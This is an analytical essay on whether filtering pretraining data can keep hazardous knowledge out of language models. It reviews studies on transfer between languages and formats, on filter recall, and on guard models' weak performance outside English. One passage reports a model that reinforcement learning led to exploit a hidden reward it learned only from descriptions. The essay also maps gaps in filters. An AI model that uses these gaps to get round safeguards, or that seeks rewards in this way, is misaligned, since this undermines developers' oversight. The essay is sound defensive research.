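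The experiments with biographies and capitals showed the same pattern, in which examples about some facts let a model use others. This weakens any protection a developer might expect from the code format, because web text is full of harmless programs with sample output. A model might then be able to use a dangerous procedure that survived filtering only as a script. However, "one piece of code" can mean many exposures, since training can go through the same code repeatedly.

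### Acting on a description

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could turn a description into behaviour. The researchers wrote descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". Another chatbot gives a country's telephone code, another gives the opposite of an adjective, and the simplest always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The training data contained no examples of these seven chatbots responding to prompts. After fine-tuning, the researchers gave the model a question addressed to one of the chatbots and checked whether the model answered as the description said.

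Repeating each description 300 times in the same words had almost no effect. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, acted correctly at most 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before training. With 300 paraphrases instead, it reached 17 percent. Adding demonstrations of three other chatbots to the training data improved the result further, but the demonstrations did not help without paraphrases. The table shows the results with both paraphrases and demonstrations for the four sizes of GPT-3. The Python column gives the average when the question looked like a line of code.

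| GPT-3 version | Average of seven tasks (percent) | Average with Python prompt | Fixed reply | Opposites | Telephone codes | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Babbage | 14 | 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curie, 6.7 billion parameters | 29 | 7 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Davinci, 175 billion | 37 | 19 | 100 | 70 | 60 | 0 |

The smallest model's 10 percent comes almost entirely from the fixed reply, which it only had to memorise. Even the small models could recall the descriptions when asked what a chatbot does, but they mostly couldn't act on them. The larger models were better at acting on them.

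Some of that growth reflects general ability, because small models are also worse at these tasks when the description is in the prompt and nothing has to transfer from training. Berglund and colleagues found that from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, accuracy with the description in the prompt grew more than accuracy from training alone. The ratio of the two accuracies showed no consistent trend, so transfer may not have grown relative to general ability.

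The models did much worse when they had to combine two documents. For example, one document said that a company called Latent made Pangolin, and another said that Pangolin answers in German. The models needed both facts to answer a question about "Latent's AI assistant" correctly. The best model averaged 9 percent across the seven tasks. However, GPT-3 answered in German most of the time with one wording of the prompt, so the low averages partly reflect the prompts used.

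Later training can also make a model act on a description that it rarely acted on before. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions and then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. The model received a small reward for positive film reviews and a much larger one for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. After 500 steps, it answered in German 88 percent of the time. A control model that was not trained on the descriptions of Pangolin never discovered the larger reward. Before reinforcement learning, LLaMA-7B trained on all the descriptions had answered in German in about 9 percent of the ordinary tests of Pangolin, so there may already have been some German answers for the reward to reinforce. A developer who tests a filtered model before its training is finished could therefore miss knowledge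 that becomes usable later.

The fine-tuning dataset was small and artificial, but that probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Accuracy fell only modestly when the researchers mixed in ordinary web text, even when it made up 80 percent of the total.

### Inferring a fact from scattered data

A model might even learn a fact that no text in the corpus states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied this with filtering in mind in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Together, the distances imply that City 50337 is Paris. When asked afterwards to identify the hidden city, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model was right 56 percent of the time, averaged over five such cities. It could also use the answer, for example to choose a typical food from the city's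 country.

Three of their other tasks come close to testing whether a model can use facts it saw only in code. The training examples were short Python programs with their output, and some of the questions were in prose. In one task, each program tossed a named coin and printed heads or tails, and the model had to estimate that coin's probability of landing heads. In another, the programs printed the results of arithmetic functions named with random letters, and the model could often write the definition of a simple function. The programs never stated these facts, so the model had to infer them from many outputs. The experiment therefore tests statistical inference as well as transfer between formats. The model needed the equivalent of at least 122 tosses to distinguish a coin with a 70 percent chance of heads from one with an 80 percent chance.

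Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on four of their five tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all four. On three of them, the two models were equally good at the training task, such as predicting the next coin toss, so GPT-4's advantage there must come from making better use of what it had learned. However, the models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them, and the researchers call for more careful experiments before drawing conclusions about model size.

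*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends work on this kind of inference to models that use facts from earlier training to interpret behaviour they encounter later. It also cites research in which models learned a behaviour and could then describe it, although nobody had described it to them. Transfer between descriptions and behaviour therefore seems to work in both directions.

A filter that judges documents one at a time can't catch a fact that no document contains. Even with perfect recall for explicit statements, it would leave in place the large amount of harmless-looking data from which a model could infer the fact. But Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 statements for each hidden city, all about the same label and all in a narrow training set. Real hints would be fewer, more varied and mixed in with unrelated text. The researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to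 be able to make such inferences about anything dangerous, which would require far more complex reasoning. Stronger models may need fewer hints, but the experiments didn't measure how few would be enough.

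## Filtering experiments and the copies a filter misses

Most of the experiments so far added facts to a model's training data or tested the model on facts that were already there. A more direct way to judge a filter is to apply it to a corpus, train a model on what is left, and test what the model knows. Every real filter misses some text, so these experiments also give some evidence about missed copies, though the researchers don't know how many there were.

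### Models trained without one part of biology

O'Brien and colleagues compared a model trained on their full corpus with models trained on two filtered versions of it. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, both versions left out everything the blocklist flagged. They differed only in the last 50 billion tokens, which included more scientific and instructional text. There, the milder filter used the classifier to let some flagged documents back in, so it removed 5.0 percent of the documents, compared with 9.4 percent for the stricter filter. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones were trained twice on some of the remaining text, perhaps including copies the filter had missed.

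The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model that always picks the longest option would score 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions to make such tricks less useful. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other, with 1,076 questions, leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

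The filtered models scored no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. When the options were visible, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on unwanted subjects. The filtered models' general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

The models scored at chance even though they trained on every document the filter missed. For models of this size, that is hard to reconcile with the idea that one missed copy is enough. Suppose only 100,000 of the 410 million pretraining documents dealt with the forget domain. A filter with 98 percent recall would miss 2,000 of them, and recall on ordinary web pages may well be lower.

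But an average can hide a few learned facts. With 1,076 questions, luck can move a score up or down by about 2.6 points, so a model could have learned around 35 of the answers and still score within the range expected from guessing. The test was also limited by how little the unfiltered model learned. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it soon after it passed 50 percent on the original questions, so after correcting for guesses, it had learned at most about a third of the answers. A model that learned so little from all the copies was unlikely to learn much from the few that a filter missed, and a stronger model might learn more from both.

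### Ignorance or poor recall

A filtered model might also have stored some facts from missed copies without being able to recall them. To look for such hidden knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models further on two passes through 24,453 documents about the topic the filter targeted, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

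Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text is a better test of whether the model already held the facts, because it can't teach the model anything about the forget domain. This training quickly undid circuit breaking, which had evidently hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. The filtered models' scores didn't change, so they probably had little hidden knowledge. This doesn't rule out facts stored from texts in other languages, since Chua and colleagues found that mixed-language articles were better than English ones at making knowledge usable across languages.

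To strengthen the filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents on the forget domain with false content, and mixed the false versions into the last stage of training. They hoped that false beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. If so, a higher score after training on missed copies would not prove that a model had learned facts from them.

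The filtered models also did well on questions about the forget domain when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and such a passage at the same time.

### Filtering words instead of documents

O'Brien and colleagues used models of only one size and left the effect of scale to future research. The best evidence on scale comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, for which Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving neighbouring subjects such as biology. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects because models this small know too little about those subjects for a filter to make a measurable difference.

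The researchers compared a filter that drops whole documents with one that works on single tokens. To build the token filter, they used a larger model's internal features to label medical tokens in a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the whole corpus. The stronger version, called removal, replaced every flagged token with a placeholder. In the weaker version, the model could still read the flagged tokens but was not trained to predict them.

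Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter as a compute slowdown, which they calculate in three steps:

1. Measure how well the filtered model predicts medical text.
2. Use the results of unfiltered models of several sizes to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model needs to predict that text equally well.
3. Divide the computation spent on the filtered model by this amount.

For the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew with the square of the parameter count, and a slowdown can be converted into a model size. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds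 to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than the smallest model in the experiment, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extending a trend line, and I would not put much weight on its exact size.

Both slowdowns were larger for larger models, but this doesn't mean that large filtered models know less medicine than small ones. This invented example, which uses arbitrary units of computation, shows why.

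| Computation spent on the filtered model | Computation an unfiltered model needs to do equally well | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The filtered model improves from row to row, because the unfiltered model it matches has ten times as much computation each time. The slowdown grows only because unfiltered models improve faster. In Rathi and Radford's results, too, the filtered models' error on medical text falls with scale, but less steeply than that of unfiltered models. A large filtered model can therefore have lower error on medical text than a small one, even though it is further behind its unfiltered counterpart. A developer who worries about what a model could help someone do needs to know the model's absolute level of ability, which the slowdown doesn't measure.

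As filtered models got larger, they fell further behind unfiltered ones, even though their larger corpora presumably contained more copies that the filter had missed. This is evidence against the claim that larger models learn so efficiently that a few missed copies can make up for the deleted text. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much more capable models, which might learn from the few samples the filter misses, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

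The largest models' answers to medical questions confirm that the filters removed usable knowledge. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the models wrote free-form answers to health questions, token filtering reduced the rate of correct answers at least tenfold, as judged by a language model. One wrong answer included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

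### Leftovers that add up

The difference between the two slowdowns suggests how much a document filter leaves behind. One of Rathi and Radford's examples is an article about growing plants in water that mentions food poisoning in passing. Only a token filter can remove just the medical words from it. The document classifier scored slightly higher at its own task than the token classifier did (0.94 against 0.89 on a combined measure of precision and recall). So the models trained with document filtering probably learned much of their remaining medicine from short passages in articles about other things, though each passage may have taught them only a little.

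Document filtering was also less durable here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Restoring the largest document-filtered model to the level of an unfiltered one would take only 1.5 times as much medical text as restoring a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. With token removal, it would take 13 times as much as with RMU. O'Brien and colleagues' document filter may have held up better because their blocklist flagged a lot of harmless biology.

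Larger filtered models needed less of this further training to catch up, as a share of their pretraining compute. This fits the idea that larger models learn more from each example. But pretraining compute grew so much with model size that the absolute amount of medical text needed may still have risen.

Rathi and Radford tested how additional mistakes affect a filter by randomly flipping some decisions of their best token classifier, which already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, but further increases had progressively less effect.

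A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to flag more text. This catches more of the forget domain but also deletes more harmless text, and the models then do somewhat worse on everything. Rathi and Radford argue that sufficiently large models can relearn the harmless subjects from what is left. They also found that token classifiers can learn from rough labels. A classifier trained only on labels for whole documents or sentences was slightly worse than one trained on labelled tokens. A strong token classifier trained on a weak one's labels outperformed the weak one, but a strong document classifier trained the same way did not.

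Flipping a filter's decisions at random, token by token, lets through scattered words from many medical sentences, whereas a real filter that fails to recognise a language lets through whole articles, with every fact intact and often repeated. The experiment shows that missed text matters in large amounts, but it can't show what a model would learn from one complete article.

### Spanish stories without a label

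Shilov and colleagues controlled how much unwanted text a filter missed. They trained models on simple children's stories in English and on Spanish translations of the same stories, with Spanish as the unwanted text, or "forget domain". They hid the labels of a chosen share of the Spanish stories so that a filter would leave those stories in the training data.

A filtered model's ability to predict Spanish rose quickly when the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. One percent of those stories, however, was about 7 million tokens, nearly all of them useful for learning the language, like the stray French in GPT-2's corpus. Shilov and colleagues did not test whether a model could use in English something it had read only in Spanish, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether facts transfer between languages.

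Its main purpose was to test an alternative to filtering called Selective Gradient Masking. The researchers kept the labelled Spanish text in the training data but let it change only a small, reserved set of parameters, which they set to zero after training. Unlabelled Spanish text could change any parameter, but it mostly changed the reserved ones, apparently because the model already relied on them for Spanish.

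To measure how much still got through to the rest of the model, they calculated the leakage:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

In one case, a model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers zeroed the reserved parameters, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens, or about 0.7 percent as many. This leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

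Leakage declined with model size only for the alternative method, so the result doesn't show that filters get safer as models grow. An ordinary model learns from every token that a filter misses, so by this definition the leakage of filtering is 100 percent at any size. Even the largest of the models tested was tiny. The researchers cite work on maliciously crafted text in which the number of texts needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. Nobody has shown that the same holds for ordinary missed copies, but if it does, a filter with fixed recall becomes less safe as the corpus grows, because it misses more copies in total.

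Sharing between languages makes missed copies more dangerous for a filter, but it might help Selective Gradient Masking. If a Russian text about biology activates the same features as an English one, it might also change mostly the parameters reserved for biology. Shilov and colleagues' second experiment could not test this, because it used only the English Wikipedia. They removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters, once by deleting the biology articles and once by also deleting those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. On Rathi and Radford's measure, the slowdowns were about 20 and 25, close to the 30 for document filtering of medicine. Selective Gradient Masking reached about 100, though it also slowed the learning of general knowledge by around 5 percent.

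Filtering did more than suppress the models' knowledge of biology. The model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million tokens of biology text to match an unfiltered model, while a model treated with unlearning needed only 13 million. But these models were too small to test Shilov and colleagues' concern that the most advanced models might learn filtered material from very little text that the filter missed.

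### Smaller effects at Anthropic

Filtering had a much weaker effect in an experiment by Anthropic. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. On questions from WMDP, the family of tests that O'Brien and colleagues also used, accuracy was 33.7 percent without filtering and 30.8 percent with it. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the accuracy above chance. Performance on harmless subjects did not drop significantly.

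Missed copies are one possible explanation for the remaining two thirds. Another is that the model could answer many of the questions using general science knowledge or clues in the answer options. Chen and colleagues also chose a filter setting that kept harmless science, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than necessary. The post describes the model only as medium-sized and doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

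Results from Chen and colleagues give another reason not to assume that a filter's recall on test documents will hold on the web. They compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model, and the best was a large model with written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when they added this classifier as a second step to the filter for the real corpus, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

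Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company did not consider filtering the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that removing only very specific information had "relatively small effects" on what models could do in these fields, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. Making a model unhelpful with such weapons would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that it became far less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models look up more information themselves.

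This is an employee's statement about internal work, not a study. It gives no model sizes, test scores or description of the filters, so outsiders can't tell how strong the filters were or what Wei means by "small". It fits the modest drop that Chen and colleagues reported, but Wei doesn't attribute the result to missed copies. If a capable model can work out specific information from general science, or find it with a search tool, even a filter with perfect recall would have little effect. That is a serious problem for filtering, but it would exist even if models shared no facts between languages.

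### Why these results don't settle the question of a single copy

None of these experiments left a known number of copies of a fact in another language within a large corpus. O'Brien et al. and Rathi and Radford both trained their models on mostly English text and tested them in English. If a Russian article got past one of their filters, the model had probably seen too little Russian to learn much from it, and English questions might not have revealed what it did learn.

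A commercial model trained on dozens of languages reads Russian well, and its corpus contains far more Russian text for a filter to miss than an English corpus does, particularly if the filter relies on English keywords. Near-chance scores from models trained on English corpora therefore probably make filtering look safer than it would be for such a model.

A direct test would combine these experiments with the method of Gaber and colleagues. Researchers would filter documents about many harmless facts out of a multilingual corpus, then put back one, ten or a hundred Russian documents about each fact. They would train models of several sizes on this corpus and ask about the facts in both Russian and English. The Russian answers would show how many copies a model needs to store a fact, and the English answers would show how much of that knowledge carries over. Scoring each fact separately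 would also reveal the few that a model learned from a single document, which an average over a whole exam can hide.

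## How evenly filters catch the same content across languages and formats

A filter's recall is an average over all the unwanted text in a corpus, so if nearly all of that text is in English, a filter can miss most of the Arabic copies and still have high overall recall. No developer seems to have published recall by language for a filter that targets hazardous science. The closest evidence comes from classifiers that detect hate speech and other abuse.

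### Why a filter built on English prose misses other text

A keyword list works only in the languages it covers, and most lists cover English best. One public list that developers use to remove obscene pages has 403 English terms, 91 French, 38 Arabic and 14 Filipino, according to Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*. They searched more than half of the training data of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, and found rare terms clearly connected to chemical weapons in substantial numbers outside English. They conclude that developers have to curate data in every language.

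Adding more words to the list doesn't fully solve the problem, because languages write words differently. Chinese and Thai put no spaces between words, so software has to find the word boundaries before it can match words against a list. Arabic attaches "and" and "the" to the following word, so a search for the exact term misses it. A listed word may also be harmless in another language. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues counted 202 million matches for the French obscenity list, and three words account for about 190 million of them. Two of the three are "con", which means "with" in Italian and Spanish, and "bitte", German for "please".

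Technical subjects are a partial exception. An English blocklist may catch an Arabic paper on a virus if the paper keeps the Latin species name, but it would probably miss a radio transcript that uses the virus's Arabic name.

Tables and code cause a different problem for a blocklist like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, which flags a document only if it contains at least two listed terms. A long article on the subject will usually contain more than two, but a data file may name a substance once in its title and then list numbers, and a script may shorten the name to a few letters. Nobody seems to have measured how much recall falls for tables and code.

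Scanned documents contain errors from optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns an image of a page into text. Suppose it misreads 2 percent of letters at random. It then has a 78 percent chance of reading a 12-letter term correctly (0.98¹²), and a 62 percent chance of reading two such terms correctly. If it misreads 5 percent of letters, the chance of getting both terms right falls to 29 percent. A long document that repeats the terms gives the filter many chances to find a clean copy of each.

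Classifiers also do badly on scans. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested a toxicity classifier, which detects abusive or violent language, on digitised books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. The classifier had been trained on modern web text, and it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters or with words such as "army" and "fear". The paper also cites earlier research in which OCR errors made toxicity classifiers less accurate.

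### Measured recall in several languages

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available systems in 11 languages. One was HurtLex, a keyword list whose makers translated it semi-automatically from an Italian source. Another was a small multilingual toxicity classifier. The other three were guard models, language models that judge whether a request to a chatbot is safe. The table shows recall in seven of the languages for hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults.

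| Language | Keyword list (percent) | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | PolyGuard, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39 | 58 | 85 | 91 | 99 |
| Spanish | 37 | 71 | 81 | 91 | 96 |
| French | 26 | 46 | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| Polish | 15 | 54 | 58 | 81 | 97 |
| Mandarin | 46 | 81 | 72 | 76 | 94 |
| Arabic | 0 | 48 | 50 | 37 | 84 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0 | 81 | 28 | 23 | 60 |

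The keyword list matched nothing in Hindi because its entries are in the Hindi script and the test sentences are in Latin letters, which is how Hindi speakers often write online. All three guard models did best in English and worst in Arabic and Hindi. *SingGuard* (2026), a report on another guard model, notes that such models often fail to flag unsafe requests in languages other than English.

A larger model did not reduce the gap. The larger Qwen3Guard was better than the smaller one in English, Spanish, French and Polish, but it caught less in Arabic and Hindi. PolyGuard had the highest recall in most languages and was trained on both Arabic and Hindi, but it missed 16 percent of the Arabic statements and 40 percent of the Hindi ones.

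A system can achieve high recall by flagging nearly everything, so Sabadin and colleagues also tested harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it. PolyGuard flagged 61 percent of these in English and 69 percent in Arabic. The toxicity classifier had 81 percent recall in Hindi, but it also flagged 58 percent of the harmless statements. In Arabic, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 37 percent of the hateful statements and 29 percent of the harmless ones, so it could barely distinguish between them.

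These figures aren't reliable estimates for a filter on hazardous biology. Hate speech without hateful words is about the hardest case for a keyword list, whereas scientific text is full of distinctive terms. The guard models' developers built them to judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, not hate speech. Each language had only about 140 hateful statements, so differences of a few points mean little. Sabadin and colleagues are connected with a company that sells moderation systems. But the drop from English to Arabic is far too large to be noise, and it appears in guard models from two developers.

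### Filters that disagree in English

Two filters can remove different content even within one language. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filtering strategies from published language models to English web pages, looking only at text that mentions a known person. The mildest strategy removed about 0.1 percent of these mentions, while the most aggressive removed up to 45 percent.

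The strategies also found different content. The most common matches for one word list were about pornography, and those for another were about racism and misogyny. Of the 2,649 sentences that the FastText classifier flagged as harmful, a second classifier, Profanity Check, flagged only 36 percent. Profanity Check flagged 2,155 sentences in total, so the two together flagged about 3,860. If every flag was correct, FastText caught at most 69 percent of the harmful sentences and Profanity Check at most 56 percent.

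Developers also filter for quality, often by keeping pages that resemble Wikipedia, but this doesn't replace a content filter. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the Wikipedia-based filter removed 15 percent of all sentences but less than 10 percent of those that the other strategies had flagged as harmful. Deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the harmful ones. A well-written article about a dangerous technique would presumably pass such a filter.

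### How developers adapt filters to each language

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2*, a corpus of 5 billion web documents in over 1,000 languages. They argue that a fixed set of rules may filter some languages inappropriately. A rule about average word length, for instance, needs different limits for Chinese and German. They trained more than 200 small models to learn how to adapt the limits, and the resulting corpus beat earlier multilingual ones in 11 of 14 languages. In some languages, a corpus that specialists had tuned by hand was still better.

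Even identifying a document's language can go wrong. Penedo and colleagues report that text mislabeled as a small language, but actually in a related and more common one, sometimes makes up over 90 percent of the small language's corpus. If a developer uses a separate filter for each language, mislabeled text goes to the wrong filter.

Classifier scores also need adjusting for each language. Sabadin and colleagues' toxicity classifier typically gave harmless statements a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a cut-off of 0.5 in both languages, it flagged 46 percent of hateful statements and 42 percent of harmless ones in French, compared with 75 percent and 58 percent in Portuguese.

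One solution is to remove a fixed share of the documents in each language. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) found that this works better than a fixed score cutoff for quality filtering. *Apertus* (2025) used this approach for toxicity, removing the 5 percent of documents with the highest scores in each of nine languages. It did not apply this filter to smaller languages, as Altemir Mariñas and colleagues note.

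But removing the same share of documents from each language doesn't give equal recall. Suppose 8 percent of the documents in one language are unwanted and 1 percent in another. Removing the 5 percent that the classifier scores highest in each language catches at most five eighths of the unwanted documents in the first, even if the classifier ranks them perfectly. In the second, at least four fifths of the removed documents are harmless. For a rare subject such as weapons biology, a developer needs to know the recall in each language, and measuring it requires labelled examples that few smaller languages have.

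### What the missed copies are worth

An example with invented counts shows how uneven recall combines with weak transfer. Suppose a corpus states a fact in 10,000 English documents and 500 Arabic ones. A filter with 99 percent recall in English and 60 percent in Arabic misses 100 English copies and 200 Arabic ones. Its overall recall is 97 percent, but two thirds of the surviving copies are in Arabic, which accounted for only 5 percent of the original copies.

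Let *c* be the cross-lingual equivalence score (the relative value of a foreign exposure) as a fraction, and assume that it is the same in both directions. The surviving copies are then worth:

for a question in English: 100 + 200*c* English exposures

for a question in Arabic: 200 + 100*c* Arabic exposures

| *c* | English question | Arabic question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.059 | 112 | 206 |
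| 0.5 | 200 | 250 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 |

The value 0.059 is the 5.9 percent that Gaber and colleagues measured in their larger English–Arabic model. At that rate, the 200 Arabic copies help the model answer an English question only as much as about 12 English copies would. But a user who translates the question into Arabic gets the benefit of all 200. Whenever *c* is below 1, the surviving Arabic copies help more with an Arabic question than with an English one.

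At *c* = 0.059, the filter cuts the value of the data for an English question by 99 percent, from about 10,030 exposures in the unfiltered corpus to 112. For an Arabic question, it cuts the value by only 81 percent, from 1,090 to 206.

Whether the model learns the fact depends on how many exposures it needs. If it needs 50, the filter fails in both languages at every value of *c*. If it needs 150, the model can answer in Arabic but not in English at *c* = 0.059, and in both languages at *c* = 0.5. If it needs 500, the filter works at every value of *c*.

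If only one Arabic copy is left, the total is *c* exposures for an English question and one for an Arabic question. Even with perfect transfer, that copy counts as no more than one exposure, so the model can learn the fact from it only if one exposure is enough.

However, a model may see the same document more than once during training. Penedo and colleagues remove near-duplicates and then repeat the documents that seem most useful, up to ten times each. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues studied the European part of the Apertus data, which comes from a related corpus. They found that about 68 percent of the high-quality documents were duplicates, and most of the repeated ones had up to eight copies. If a filter misses a document, the model could therefore see it eight or ten times, though repeating the same wording may teach it less than different texts would.

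The example assumes that all copies are equally informative and that exposures add up. There isn't even a rough value of *c* for tables and code, so nobody can do the same calculation for a fact that survives in a spreadsheet.

### Remedies and what they cost

In the example, the developer gains most by improving the Arabic filter. Raising English recall from 99 to 99.5 percent would remove 50 more copies, but at *c* = 0.059 it would still leave 203 exposures for an Arabic question. Raising Arabic recall from 60 to 90 percent instead would leave 56 exposures for an Arabic question and 103 for an English one.

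A developer can translate all text into English and then use an English filter on it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared how reliably toxicity classifiers ranked toxic texts above harmless ones, using both the original texts and English translations. Translating first gave better results in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier had been trained on similar text in the original language, and in three of seven when one had.

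Translation helped more in languages with plenty of web text and good translation software, and least where filters are already weakest. Some language models also refused to translate toxic passages, which could leave out documents that a filter needs to check. Fine-tuning a model on translation reduced the refusals but could make detection worse in languages with little data.

The translation would also have to come before the blocklist, because otherwise a document without English keywords would never reach the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, which read only flagged documents, used about 0.8 percent of the computation for training. Running a model on a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training it on one. Translating a corpus with a 3.3-billion-parameter model, one of the translators in the Meta study, would therefore add about 16 percent to the computation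 for training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same text. For a 200-billion-parameter model, it would add about half a percent.

Multilingual classifiers can filter text without translating it first, though their developers often use translation to make the training data. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages, some of them machine-translated from English. *CREST* (2025) trains on 13 widely used languages and relies on their similarity to others to cover 100. *PL-Guard* (2025), which tests safety classifiers in Polish, warns that translated examples may miss the nuances of a language. The quality classifier in *Judging Quality Across Languages* did work on Arabic, Thai and Chinese without training on them, but some of the test examples were translated and may be easier to classify than text by native speakers.

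Larger filters also take longer to run. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that Celadon, the classifier that Arnett and colleagues built for scanned text, processes 100,000 samples in 5 minutes, while the language model that labelled its training data takes 3.4 hours. At those rates, 5 billion documents of similar length would take Celadon about 4,200 hours and the language model about 170,000. But Celadon may need adapting before it works on ordinary web pages, so a developer may have to train several specialised classifiers.

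For other formats, a developer can rewrite the training examples in those formats. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers put both harmful and harmless requests into tables, code blocks and data formats such as JSON, so the classifier has to rely on the content rather than the format. This might also help a corpus filter detect a dangerous procedure in a script, but HaloGuard's developers wrapped ordinary requests in these formats rather than using real programs or spreadsheets.

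A developer can also set a lower threshold for languages where recall is poor. This removes more harmless text, especially where the classifier is weakest. When Sabadin and colleagues added common words back to their English keyword list, its recall rose from 39 to 54 percent, but the share of harmless statements it flagged rose from 53 to 70 percent. Their harmless statements were hard cases, so the share of harmless text lost from an ordinary corpus would be smaller.

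That loss does the most harm in languages with less training text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that filtering Arabic text more strictly for quality, and repeating what remained to make up the difference, made models worse. A developer might accept a small loss in a model's overall ability, but people who use the model in Arabic would bear most of it, losing harmless scientific knowledge as well as the dangerous kind.

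Once a filter has found an unwanted English document, it could also look for translations of it. Ordinary duplicate removal won't do this. Penedo and colleagues search only within each language, using sequences of five words. If *s* is the share of these sequences that two documents have in common, their settings find the pair with a probability of:

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

The method has a 77 percent chance of matching two documents when *s*, their overlap in five-word sequences, is 0.75, and a 5 percent chance when *s* is 0.5. An English article and its Arabic translation share almost no five-word sequences, so *s* is close to zero and the method misses the pair.

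To match documents across languages, a developer could use a multilingual model that turns each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then remove documents whose numbers are close to those of a known unwanted document. The Apertus developers already compute such numbers for their toxicity classifiers, so this might add little computation. With a loose definition of "close", the filter would delete harmless articles on the same subject, while a strict one would let it find translations but miss texts that someone wrote independently in Arabic.
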